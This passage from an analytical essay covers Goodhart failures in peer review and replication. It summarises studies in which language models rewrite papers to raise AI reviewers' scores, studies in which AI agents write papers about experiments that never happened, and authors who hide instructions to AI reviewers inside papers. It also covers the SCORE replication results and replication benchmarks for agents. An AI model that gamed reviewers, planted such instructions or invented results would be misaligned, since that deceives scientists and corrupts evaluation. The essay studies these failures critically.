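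For a single decision, this disagreement makes the measure imprecise but still useful. Both committees did much better than chance, and a paper with a higher score is still more likely to be the better one. A conference that knows how noisy its reviews are can allow for the noise, for example by not treating a spotlight as proof that a paper is better than an ordinary accepted one.

Resubmission is different because authors exploit the noise in reviewing. If they resubmit because employers count acceptances, the failure is adversarial, a non-causal cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. A paper one standard deviation above average is 3.5 times as likely as an average paper to be accepted on one try, but only twice as likely within four tries, so acceptance becomes weaker evidence of quality even though reviewers are no worse.

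## Papers revised to raise the scores of AI reviewers

An author who resubmits a rejected paper waits months for a new panel of human reviewers and can't control whether the panel's errors help or hurt the paper. If the paper will go to an AI reviewer (a language model that reads a paper and returns a review with a score), the author can privately run a similar model, change the text and see a new score within minutes. In 2026, four research groups measured how much scores rise when a language model rewrites a paper without any new research.

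### AI reviews and machine-written papers at conferences

AI reviewing is already common, though most of it is unofficial. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews of papers under review at ICLR 2026. Pangram, which sells a detector of machine-written text, classed 21% of them as entirely machine-written. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, report from the same source that people wrote only 43% without any AI help. Both figures are estimates, because such detectors make mistakes.

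Conferences differ in how much AI reviewing they allow. AAAI, a large general AI conference, published official AI reviews next to the human ones in 2026. ICML 2026 let authors choose whether their reviewers could use language models in limited ways or not at all. It then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, after finding that some reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had used them. Agents4Science, a small conference held in 2025, let AI systems act as both authors and reviewers.

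In 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI ran an early test of machine-written papers on human reviewers. With the organizers' consent, it submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop, all produced by the second version of The AI Scientist, its system for automating research and writing up the results. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that one paper scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as it had agreed to do.

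One success in three is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. Workshops also accept a larger share of papers than main conferences do, and Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of the system's first version, which found that coding errors stopped five of twelve proposed experiments. Four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

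### Four experiments on presentation

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), Yang, Sha and colleagues had a language model revise more than 500 recent preprints with middling AI review scores in response to an AI reviewer's comments. The model revised each paper for up to eight rounds, keeping a revision only if the reviews improved. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work and discussion, and rephrase the methods, but it could not change the experiments, figures, equations or numerical results.

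Baumann and colleagues tested a much lighter treatment, which they call "paper laundering." They gave a language model the paper and one AI review of it, and the model rewrote the whole paper once for about 25 cents. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so the content did not stay exactly the same.

Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. They rewrote it in three ways, by keeping the exact meaning, by writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and by overstating the paper's contribution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, asked which features of the writing affect the scores. They rewrote each paper in opposite directions on six features, for example claiming novelty assertively in one version and cautiously in another. They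 also made versions that shifted all six features in the favorable direction at once.

| Treatment | Papers | AI reviewers | Gain on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated revision with the reviewer's comments | Over 500 preprints | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | 1.21 on average |
| Single rewrite of the whole paper | 60 ICLR submissions | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.45 on average |
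| New abstract | 80 rejected conference papers | GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.88 and 1.31, among the 38% of papers with a statistically significant gain |
| All six rhetorical features at once | 120 ICLR submissions | GPT-5.5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.20 on average |

The gains differ so much partly because the groups calculated them differently. Yang and colleagues reported the best version found in a search, while Li, Wang and colleagues averaged over every rewrite. The figures in the abstract study exclude papers that didn't clearly gain. If those papers gained nothing, the average over all papers was about 0.3 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.5 for Gemini 3 Flash.

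In the rhetoric study, the gain also depended on which models rewrote and reviewed the papers. Papers rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.38 points on average, and those rewritten by GPT-5.5 gained 0.03. The Opus rewrites gained about 0.50 points with the three small, cheap reviewers and 0.18 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Rewriting may raise scores less when the reviewer is a stronger model, but two such models are too few to show it.

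### Luck in the scores

An AI reviewer gives the same paper different scores on different runs, so a search that keeps the best-scoring version partly selects for luck. Suppose a paper's average score varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points from one set of reviews to the next. The best of eight sets would then be about 0.43 points above the paper's usual score, even with no change to the text. If Yang and colleagues measured their gain with the same scores that picked the winning version, luck of this size would account for about a third of it.

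Similarly, in the rhetoric study, papers that an AI reviewer had first scored 8 or higher tended to score lower after rewriting, and papers with low first scores tended to score higher. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, four of the five reviewers gave higher average scores to papers they had first scored 4 or 5, even when it had changed features in the unfavorable direction. Some of this is regression to the mean, as Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge, since most papers got only one review from each model.

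To guard against luck, Li, Zhang and colleagues collected eight reviews of each version and tested whether the difference was significant. With three kinds of rewriting and a 5% error rate for each, chance could produce a success for at most 15% of papers, well below the observed 38%. On 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, however, the success rate was 20% with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 mini it was 5%, or one paper, which is about what chance would give.

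### What the reviewers rewarded

In the rhetoric study, emphasis on the paper's reported comparisons made the largest difference. Stronger emphasis raised scores by 0.29 points and weaker emphasis lowered them by 0.30. Assertive claims of novelty raised scores by 0.19 points, while cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. More complex vocabulary and sentences had almost no effect. A stricter prompt that told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

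Yang and colleagues likewise found that changing how a paper describes its relation to earlier work raised scores more than polishing its sentences. One reviewer complained that a paper used only two datasets. The revised text presented the same two datasets as complementary, and the reviewer then counted them as a strength. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6 without any new experiments.

Reviewers saw greater strengths in 86.1% of revision rounds, but in 31.6% they judged the weaknesses more severe than before. Scores for papers with real gaps in their experiments stopped rising at around 5.0 to 5.5. With both Claude reviewers, the average revised paper still scored below 6, the lowest score on the ICLR scale that favors acceptance.

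None of the four groups includes human reviewers' scores for the revised papers among its main results. Li, Zhang and colleagues define an acceptable rewrite as one that experts would rate about the same as the original, but they assume that their rewrites meet this standard and don't test it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, caution that a change in score when the content stays the same shows only that the reviewer is sensitive to presentation. It doesn't distinguish clearer writing from manipulation, or show that any conference's decisions would change.

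Some evidence suggests that clarity isn't the main reason for the gains. In the study of revised abstracts, the reviewers' ratings of soundness and contribution rose more than their ratings of presentation, and the new abstracts were no more fluent than the old ones by an automatic measure. Expert readers could settle the question by scoring either the original or the revised version of each paper without knowing which one they had.

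### Fabricated papers

The presentation experiments start from real research, but in *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had AI agents write papers about experiments that never took place. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, the AI reviewers tested accepted up to 82% of these papers, depending on the condition. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it an accepting score. These results don't show how human reviewers would have done.

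A human or machine reviewer who sees only the finished paper may have little evidence to judge it by. Liu, Wang and colleagues also cite an audit of two automated research systems for hidden faults such as leaked test data. An auditor classified 53.7% of cases correctly from the manuscripts alone, and 81.5% when it also had the records of the work.

Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid.

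### How useful AI reviews are

Authors and reviewers often find AI feedback helpful, and it can be useful to them even if the AI's scores are inaccurate. In a survey during AAAI's trial, which Baumann and colleagues describe, participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that people had missed. But they also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. At ICLR 2025, a language model commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of those who received comments revised their reviews.

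On 60 ICLR papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores, compared with 0.49 between AI reviewers. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, against 4.3 for people. If each AI score is a shared judgment plus independent noise, averaging many AI reviewers would raise the correlation with human scores only to 0.15/√0.49, or about 0.21, so a second AI reviewer is a poor check on the first.

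Human scores were also better than AI scores at predicting which papers ICLR accepted. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, human averages reached 0.822 and AI averages 0.710. The comparison somewhat favors people, because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

There are signs that AI reviewers consistently give novelty too little weight. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people tended to select the proposals they rated as more novel, while the language model GPT-4o did not. Disagreement with people doesn't by itself prove that AI reviewers are wrong, because human reviewers also disagree with one another a lot.

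### The four tests

Rewriting a paper is an intervention, but it can't make the findings truer or more important if they stay the same. Any score gain that isn't luck is therefore causal Goodhart, at least for those two parts of research value. The third part, usefulness to later work, is less clear-cut because people can build more easily on a well-explained paper. The Scientific Thinker failed in a similar way, because it could write whatever its citation-trained judge scored highly.

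Revising a paper also becomes adversarial when an author knows that a conference uses an AI reviewer and tunes the paper to it. An author who asks a language model for clearer prose, and happens to get a higher score from a similar model, isn't gaming the review. Li, Zhang and colleagues came close to testing whether hiding the reviewer's identity would help, by tuning abstracts to one model and scoring them with another. Fewer papers gained than when one model did both, but those that did gained about as much. Hiding the reviewer's identity would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it, because the models share many preferences.

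There is less evidence of extremal failure, which would appear if a long search produced papers unlike any the reviewer was built to judge. Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting made papers more alike, raising the average similarity between pairs of papers, based on their abstracts and introductions, from 0.497 to 0.529. In the abstract study, a search with about 17 times the usual budget added roughly a point to one paper's score. But in the rhetoric study, repeated rewriting raised scores little after the second round. *BadScientist* is a better candidate for extremal failure, since human reviewers rarely see a complete paper with no experiments behind it, and a reviewer might reasonably treat detailed results as evidence that someone had obtained them.

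### A game between authors and reviewers

The experiments don't cover how authors and reviewers respond to one another over time. Liu, Wang and colleagues model this as a game. Each author chooses between writing for acceptance and doing exploratory research, which is less certain to be well received. Each reviewer chooses between checking carefully and judging by easily checked signals of merit, called proxy review. Both people and machines can make any of these choices. Participants shift toward whichever choice currently benefits them more.

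Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are proxy reviews. The advantage of writing for acceptance, and the advantage of proxy review, are

$$D_A = \alpha + \beta y \qquad\qquad D_R = \gamma + \kappa x$$

Here β is positive if proxy review favors papers written for acceptance, and κ is positive if such papers add to reviewers' workload and make checking harder. There are two stable outcomes if each advantage changes sign, meaning that α and γ are negative while α + β and γ + κ are positive. Either everyone explores and reviews carefully, or everyone writes for acceptance and reviews by proxy. If β or κ is zero, the two groups no longer reinforce each other's behavior, and these outcomes can't both be stable.

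In one example, an acceptance adds 1 to an author's payoff, writing a paper for acceptance subtracts 0.1, and writing an exploratory paper subtracts 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of papers written for acceptance and 65% of exploratory papers, while proxy reviewers accept 65% and 45%. Under careful review, the average payoff is 0.45 for exploration and 0.35 for writing for acceptance. Under proxy review, it is 0.25 for exploration and 0.55 for writing for acceptance. Writing for acceptance therefore has the higher payoff once more than 25% of reviews are proxy reviews, and the example assumes that reviewers tip towards proxy review once more than 50% of authors write for acceptance. If 30% of reviews are proxy reviews and 60% of authors write for acceptance, both shares are above their thresholds, and the community moves towards proxy review even though 70% of its reviews are still careful.

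Both outcomes have a 65% acceptance rate, so a conference would publish the same number of papers in either case. If an accepted paper written for acceptance is worth 0.6 of an exploratory one, the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. If it is worth 1.2, the value rises to 0.78, so whether the bad outcome is worse for science depends on the assumed quality of these papers. If automated tools let authors submit two papers written for acceptance in the time that one exploratory paper takes, they earn 0.70 under careful review, compared with 0.45 for exploring, and the careful outcome is no longer stable.

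In the example, an institution could restore careful review by paying for careful checks of more than 75% of papers, or by paying reviewers more than 0.2 per careful review. A temporary payment works only if it lasts until each group has reason to continue without it. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any conference. The 21% of ICLR reviews that Pangram classed as machine-written can't be compared with the 25% tipping point, because a machine-written review isn't necessarily less careful than a human one.

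You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, reach a related conclusion by modelling a shortage of checking. In their model, a conference verifies a share q of its papers and judges the rest by a proxy. An author divides effort between seeking truth and polishing the proxy, and gains (1 − q)γ per unit of effort spent on polishing. Here γ (not the same quantity as Liu and colleagues' γ) is higher if tools make polishing easier. If (1 − q)γ is at least as large as the return on the first bit of truth-seeking effort, the author does best to make no such effort. Suppose that first return is 2 and the return falls steadily to zero at full effort. With 10% of papers verified and γ = 1.5, the author does best to spend about a third of their effort on truth. If better writing tools raise γ to 2.5, the best share is zero.

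### The leading type with AI reviewers

Regressional error is probably the main failure in human reviewers' scores, and causal failure probably becomes the main one once authors revise papers against an AI reviewer. The true value of the papers is unknown, so this is an interpretation, but the size of the effects supports it. At NeurIPS 2014, differences in individual opinion added noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, close to the 1.21 points that papers gained from repeated revision. The two figures come from different scales and reviewers, but a human reviewer's opinion is as likely to lower a paper's score as to raise it, while revision mostly raises it.

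The harm depends on which papers are revised. If every paper gained 1.21 points, the ranking would stay the same, as the ranking of models did when their accuracy fell on the new ImageNet photographs. If only one average paper gained 1.2 points, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, that paper would move from the middle of the ranking into the top 16%. Papers that AI reviewers first rated poorly also tend to gain the most, so even if every paper is revised, the scores of weak and strong papers move closer together and become less informative.

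Nobody has measured how many authors tune their papers to AI reviewers, and AAAI's official AI reviews only supplemented human ones. So far, noise and the AI reviewers' biases may therefore explain more of the gap between AI scores and research value than deliberate revision does. That would probably change if a conference let an AI score decide acceptance, since Li, Zhang and colleagues report that optimizing an abstract costs about one dollar and takes about five minutes.

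## The SCORE replications of social and behavioural science

Rewriting a paper can raise its score from an AI reviewer but can't change what another team finds when it tests the same claim on new data. Replication takes far more work than reading a paper, so most earlier evidence came from fairly small projects within one discipline. In April 2026, *Nature* published the main results of a much broader program, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), in which 865 researchers checked findings from across the social and behavioral sciences. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the program. Zimmer (2026), writing in the *New York Times*, traces the idea to Adam Russell, a DARPA program manager who wanted a kind of credit score for research.

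### Results of 274 replications

Tyner and colleagues reported the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They drew papers at random from those published in 62 well-known journals between 2009 and 2018, and selected claims with a positive result, usually a statistically significant one. The final sample is not random, because teams took on the claims they had the resources and expertise to test. They completed replications of 274 claims from 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers, covering 54 journals. They recorded their analysis plans in advance, and independent reviewers checked the designs, as did an original author where one agreed to help.

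Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the usual criterion of a statistically significant result with the original pattern. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate is 49.3% if each paper counts once. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and differences of this size between fields could easily be due to chance.

In 9.7% of papers, the replication found a significant result with the opposite pattern. If none of the original effects existed, a two-sided test at the 5% level would give a significant opposite result in only about 2.5% of replications. Luck in the original studies is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and some effects probably differ between the populations, periods or methods of the two studies.

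The replications also found smaller effects. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect correlation, the median effect was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it explains, so the typical effect explained about 6% of the variation in an outcome in the original studies and about 1% in the replications.

### How selecting positive results inflates effects

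Effects can shrink this much even if every researcher is honest and every analysis is correct. Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.10, and many teams each measure it in 206 people, the median sample size of the original papers. Their estimates will vary around 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.07. An estimate has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, and about 30% of the teams' estimates will. If journals publish only those, the average published estimate will be 0.18. A new team that reports whatever it finds will get 0.10 on average.

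The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, with the same true correlation of 0.10.

| People per study | Smallest significant estimate | Studies that reach significance | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 206 | 0.14 | 30% | 0.18 |
| 545 | 0.08 | 65% | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 99% | 0.10 |

With 100 people per study, the filter alone produces SCORE's drop from 0.25 to 0.10. With 206, it produces about half the drop. These figures are rough, because real studies differ in size and in the true effects they look for. The rest could come from smaller studies, from researchers trying several analyses, or from real differences between the original and the new conditions.

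Tyner and colleagues expected some regression to the mean because they had replicated only positive results, but they didn't estimate how much of the decline it explains. To measure how selective this rule was, they kept every outcome they identified in a subsample of 200 papers, significant or not, and estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 (89.6%) were significant. Leaving out the other tenth can't have inflated the effects much. But if true effects are usually close to 0.10, far fewer than 90% of studies with 206 people should reach significance, so most of the selection probably happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up and journals decided what to accept.

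Another of their results fits this account. The median effect fell from 0.28 to 0.11 when teams collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 when they used existing data that the original researchers had not used. Studies of existing data often use large surveys, so their estimates depend less on luck and should shrink less when replicated. Tyner and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two groups of replications also covered different mixes of disciplines.

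Inflated original effect sizes also make replications look more decisive than they are. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 people, the median size, will detect it only 65% of the time. Tyner and colleagues therefore stress that one failed replication doesn't show that the original claim was wrong.

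### Thirteen definitions of success

Researchers have not agreed on how to decide whether a claim has replicated. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The highest rate came from testing whether the original and new evidence were significant when pooled. That criterion is generous, because the original evidence was already significant. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect lay within the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the new data.

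The criteria can reward opposite choices of sample size. Suppose the original study found a correlation of 0.25 and the replication finds 0.10. If the replication has 545 people, its result is significant, so it succeeds on the usual criterion. Its confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes 0.25, so it fails on the interval criterion. With only 100 people, the same estimate is not significant, so the replication fails on the usual criterion. But its interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.29, which includes 0.25, so it succeeds on the interval criterion. A team that wanted to pass the interval test would therefore have an incentive to run a small, imprecise study.

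The choice of replication criterion matters little when researchers are only describing a literature. But a university that paid for replicable work would have to name its criterion in advance, because anyone free to choose it afterwards could change the success rate by up to 46 percentage points without running another experiment.

### Other checks and human forecasts

Replication is expensive, so a cheaper check that gave the same answer would be useful. SCORE also tested reproduction, in which researchers repeat the original analysis on the original data, and robustness, in which they analyze those data in other reasonable ways. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, coordinated much of the program. According to its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers tried to reproduce 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result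 for 74% of them. To test robustness, at least five analysts worked independently on each of 100 papers, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion.

These checks were poor substitutes for one another. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three pairs of measures, although the way SCORE chose papers for the robustness tests probably distorted one of these. Education had the highest replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and one of the highest reproduction rates (70%). Other possible signs of credibility correlated only weakly with these measures (median absolute correlation 0.08).

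People's forecasts were more informative. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues, describes two ways of getting forecasts for 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys that rewarded accuracy and traded assets whose value depended on replication outcomes. In repliCATS, groups discussed the claims and the researchers combined their estimates. The Center for Open Science gives success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods.

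Those figures come from each method's best-performing metric and match the tops of the ranges that Mody and colleagues report. The medians were 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, each method gave the higher forecast to the one that replicated about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison used only 37 replications, so a measured accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 85%, and the gap between the methods is two papers. Automated forecasts in the same program were less reliable.

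Experts can therefore pick out many weak findings by reading, as the bettors on the earlier replication projects did. But a forecast is a proxy for a replication, which is a proxy for truth. Forecasters also work from the published claim, so an author could in principle sway them by writing it differently.

### A retracted claim of high replicability

The papers in SCORE came out between 2009 and 2018, when few authors would have expected anyone to repeat their study. Authors now face more pressure to show that their work would hold up. A 2025 US executive order directs federal agencies to follow research standards that include reproducibility. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed* (2026), the psychologist Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, calls the order's use of open-science ideas counterproductive.

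Nosek was also an author of the best-known attempt to show that researchers can achieve high replicability on purpose. In November 2023, John Protzko and co-authors from four laboratories reported on 16 new findings in *Nature Human Behaviour*. By their account, the laboratories had used large samples, run confirmatory tests, shared their methods and preregistered their studies (recorded their plans in advance). They then tried to replicate one another's findings, and reported that 86% of attempts gave the expected effect with a significant result. When one laboratory replicated another's finding, they reported, the effect was 97% as large as the original. Earlier projects had replicated about half of the findings they tested. The Center for Open Science, which Nosek directs, took the paper as evidence that reforms in social science were on the right track.

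The journal retracted the paper on September 24, 2024. A blog post, *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), reproduces the editors' reasons. The editors found that the authors had misstated the project's original hypotheses and had wrongly stated that they preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title. They also found that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had reported their data and analyses incompletely.

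The case began with *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer. They pointed out that the project's original plan was to test a "decline effect", not to study replicability. The decline effect is the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon makes it weaker on later investigation. They also objected that the design couldn't show that rigorous practices had caused the high rate.

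Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, was one of the reviewers in the journal's investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she reports that the "original discoveries" in the paper were sometimes the laboratories' pilot studies and sometimes the confirmatory studies that followed. The paper also claimed that the laboratories had preregistered the pilots, but she could find only a handful of these preregistrations.

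The choice of baseline matters because of the significance filter. Suppose laboratories run pilots with 100 people on effects whose true size is 0.10, and pursue only the significant ones. The pilots they pursue will average 0.25. The confirmatory test and another laboratory's replication are fresh measurements, so both will average 0.10. The replication effect will therefore be 100% of the confirmatory effect but only 40% of the pilot effect, the same proportion as SCORE's medians. By the Center for Open Science's account, the 97% was a comparison with the confirmatory tests, while earlier projects had compared their replications with published results that had passed a filter. A figure near 100% is therefore roughly what regression to the mean predicts, whether or not the practices improved the laboratories' ideas.

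The authors replied partly with an apology, writing, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). They also said they would accept the journal's invitation to submit a new manuscript. In the comments under Hullman's post, one of the critics rejected this account, saying that the editors had only left open the possibility of a different paper. The critic also said the problem went beyond an embarrassing mistake, because the paper had obscured the study's original purpose. Another commenter didn't oppose the retraction but pointed out that a great many published papers with the same faults stay in print.

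This kind of failure can happen without any intention to deceive. An outcome that researchers choose after seeing the data will tend to look better than it is, as the most striking of twenty analyses does. The closest of the four types is regressional error, made worse by people with a stake in the result. Here it affected a study of the practices that should prevent it.

### Laboratories that compete on output

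One might hope that the threat of a failed replication would drive careless laboratories out. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath examined this idea with a simulation in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). Their laboratories test hypotheses, most of which are false, and gain prestige by publishing positive results. Each one has a statistical power W, the chance that it detects a true effect, and a level of effort e. The chance that it reports a false effect as real is

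$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1 - W)e}$$

More effort lowers the false positive rate but also slows the laboratory down. At a power of 80%, an effort of 75 gives a false positive rate of 5%, and an effort of 1 gives 67%. If one hypothesis in ten is true, 36% of positive results are false at an effort of 75, and 88% at an effort of 1.

In the model, old laboratories close and new ones copy the methods of the most successful. Nobody cheats or is deliberately careless. Effort still falls over the generations, because the laboratories that publish most put the least effort into each test, and false discoveries accumulate.

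Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories replicate published results, and a laboratory lost a lot of prestige when its finding failed to replicate. Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Failed replications hurt most careless laboratories badly, but a few escape by luck, and those few can end up with more prestige than any careful laboratory. For example, if failed replications ruin 95 of 100 careless laboratories, the next generation may copy the other five, which is the best-of-n problem again.

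The model is a simplification, and real committees consider more than publication counts. But it suggests that occasional replication can't repair a system that still rewards output, even if the replications are accurate.

### Replicable results that are wrong

Devezer had questioned the goal itself before she criticized the 2023 paper. In a 2019 paper, she and her colleagues simulated scientists comparing rival models of data. The researchers knew which model was true. Reproducible results didn't guarantee that the simulated scientists would settle on the true model, and results that failed to reproduce were not necessarily false.

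A misleading finding can replicate reliably. Suppose children who own more books do better at school, entirely because of their parents' education. New surveys with large samples will almost always find the same correlation. But if the original paper concluded that giving children books raises their grades, it was wrong, and replicating the correlation would not reveal the mistake. Tyner and colleagues likewise warn that an original study and its replication may share confounds or faulty measures. The Center for Open Science, even while promoting the 2023 paper, noted that a highly replicable finding could be trivial.

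### Applying the four tests

A replication tests for regressional Goodhart because it measures the same claim again with new sampling error, and the drop in effect size from 0.25 to 0.10 is what regressional Goodhart predicts. Regressional error is probably the main reason that published effects exceed replicated ones, and the preference for positive results makes that error much larger. This is an interpretation, since Tyner and colleagues did not sort the failures by type.

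Replication records also depend partly on luck. If half of a laboratory's findings replicate on average, there is a 3% chance that all five findings tested will replicate. Among 200 such laboratories, about six would have a perfect record. If a funder rewarded those six, only about half of their next findings would replicate on average.

Replications detect extremal failure only when their conditions differ from those of the original study. In SCORE, the best sign of extremal failure is the significant results with the opposite pattern. A replication that closely copies the original population and procedure is more likely to succeed but is a weaker test of how far the claim holds, so a researcher who wants a success has a reason to ask for a close copy.

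Replication can miss a causal failure altogether, as the example of the books shows, because the second study repeats the first one's mistake. SCORE also can't show how easily authors could raise a success rate without making their research more valuable, since nobody in the sample was trying to. It comes close to the hidden-proxy condition of the adversarial test, because the authors could not have aimed at replications that nobody had yet announced. SCORE lacks a comparison set of papers whose authors knew that someone would replicate them.

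Those authors could succeed simply and honestly by asking safer questions. In an invented example, two laboratories each test ten hypotheses with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Replications confirm 90% of true positives and 2.5% of false positives. A true finding is worth 1 if the question was safe and 30 if it was risky.

| | Safe questions | Risky questions |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses out of ten | 9 | 1 |
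| Expected positive results | 7.25 | 1.25 |
| Positive results that replicate | 89% | 59% |
| Expected value of the true findings | 7.2 | 24 |

If a ministry pays for replicable results, the second laboratory can raise its rate from 59% to 89% by switching to safe questions, but the value of its work will fall by 70%. This is a causal failure, and also an adversarial one if the laboratory switches to get the money. Replication can't detect the failure, because every safe finding in the example that replicates is almost certainly true. If the ministry instead closes the laboratories with the lowest rates, the same value is lost without any laboratory changing its questions. Tyner and colleagues write that the optimal rate of replication is unknown, since research that takes risks on unlikely ideas will produce many false leads and occasional large benefits.

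## Replication scores as targets for automated systems

In SCORE, people tested claims that others had made. An automated research system can both make and test claims, and its developers can use replication as a score in three ways. A model can forecast, without running an experiment, whether a claim would replicate. An agent can repeat a published experiment and compare the results. A system can test a claim on new data, which is replication in the full sense.

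### Machine forecasts

SCORE tested machine forecasts alongside human ones, and the Center for Open Science names three machine methods. Synthetic Markets, from a team at Pennsylvania State University, is a prediction market in which bots trade. MACROSCORE, from a team at the University of Southern California, and A+, from the company TwoSix Technologies, are automated systems that assess claims. None of the three consistently predicted which claims would replicate, although the human forecasters did fairly well. The Center recommends some caution about earlier studies that reported success with machine forecasts.

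Such disappointments may occur because there are few replications to learn from. Suppose a developer tries 100 forecasting models with no skill on 50 claims, half of which replicated. Each model will be right about half the time, give or take 7 points, and the best will be right about 68% of the time. On new claims, that model will fall back to about 50%. This is regressional error, and more data would reduce it. The Scientific Judge learned to predict citations from 720,341 pairs of papers, but SCORE produced replications of only 274 claims.

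A machine forecast, like an AI reviewer's score, is a weak target because an author can keep revising a draft and rerunning the program until the forecast rises. For example, if the program has learned to associate cautious wording with replicable findings, the author can easily add such wording.

### Agents that repeat published experiments

Reproduction benchmarks differ in how much of the original work they give the agent. Some supply the authors' code and ask the agent to run it, some hide parts of the code, and some supply only the paper. Replica, the benchmark in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), supplies only the paper. It has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. The agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to produce the figure by running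 the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary. Falck and colleagues call this replication, though it is closer to reproduction because the target is an already published result.

Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 242 of the tasks. It directs Codex, running GPT-5.5. Another copy of Codex judged each attempt, with access to the code and the original figure. It scored five things from 0 to 1: the match with the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the experiment described, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. The reward was the average of the five scores. By this measure, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of test tasks from other sciences. On the test tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

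Matching the figure and supporting the claim together make up 40% of the reward. If a published claim is false, an agent that runs the experiment flawlessly and finds no effect could score 0 on both, and so at most 0.6 overall, while an equally careful agent that gets the published pattern by luck could score 1. The problem may be small on Replica, since its papers are well known and most of their claims probably hold. Falck and colleagues also hid the original figure from the model that wrote the scoring guides, so that the guides would not overemphasize its details.

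Twenty experts also provided 117 rankings of attempts. The experts preferred Faraday to the other two systems on attempts where the judge gave Faraday the advantage. This supports the judge's verdicts in Faraday's favor, but the judge and the agent that wrote Faraday's code were both GPT-5.5, so they may miss the same problems.

### The rule against scoring agreement

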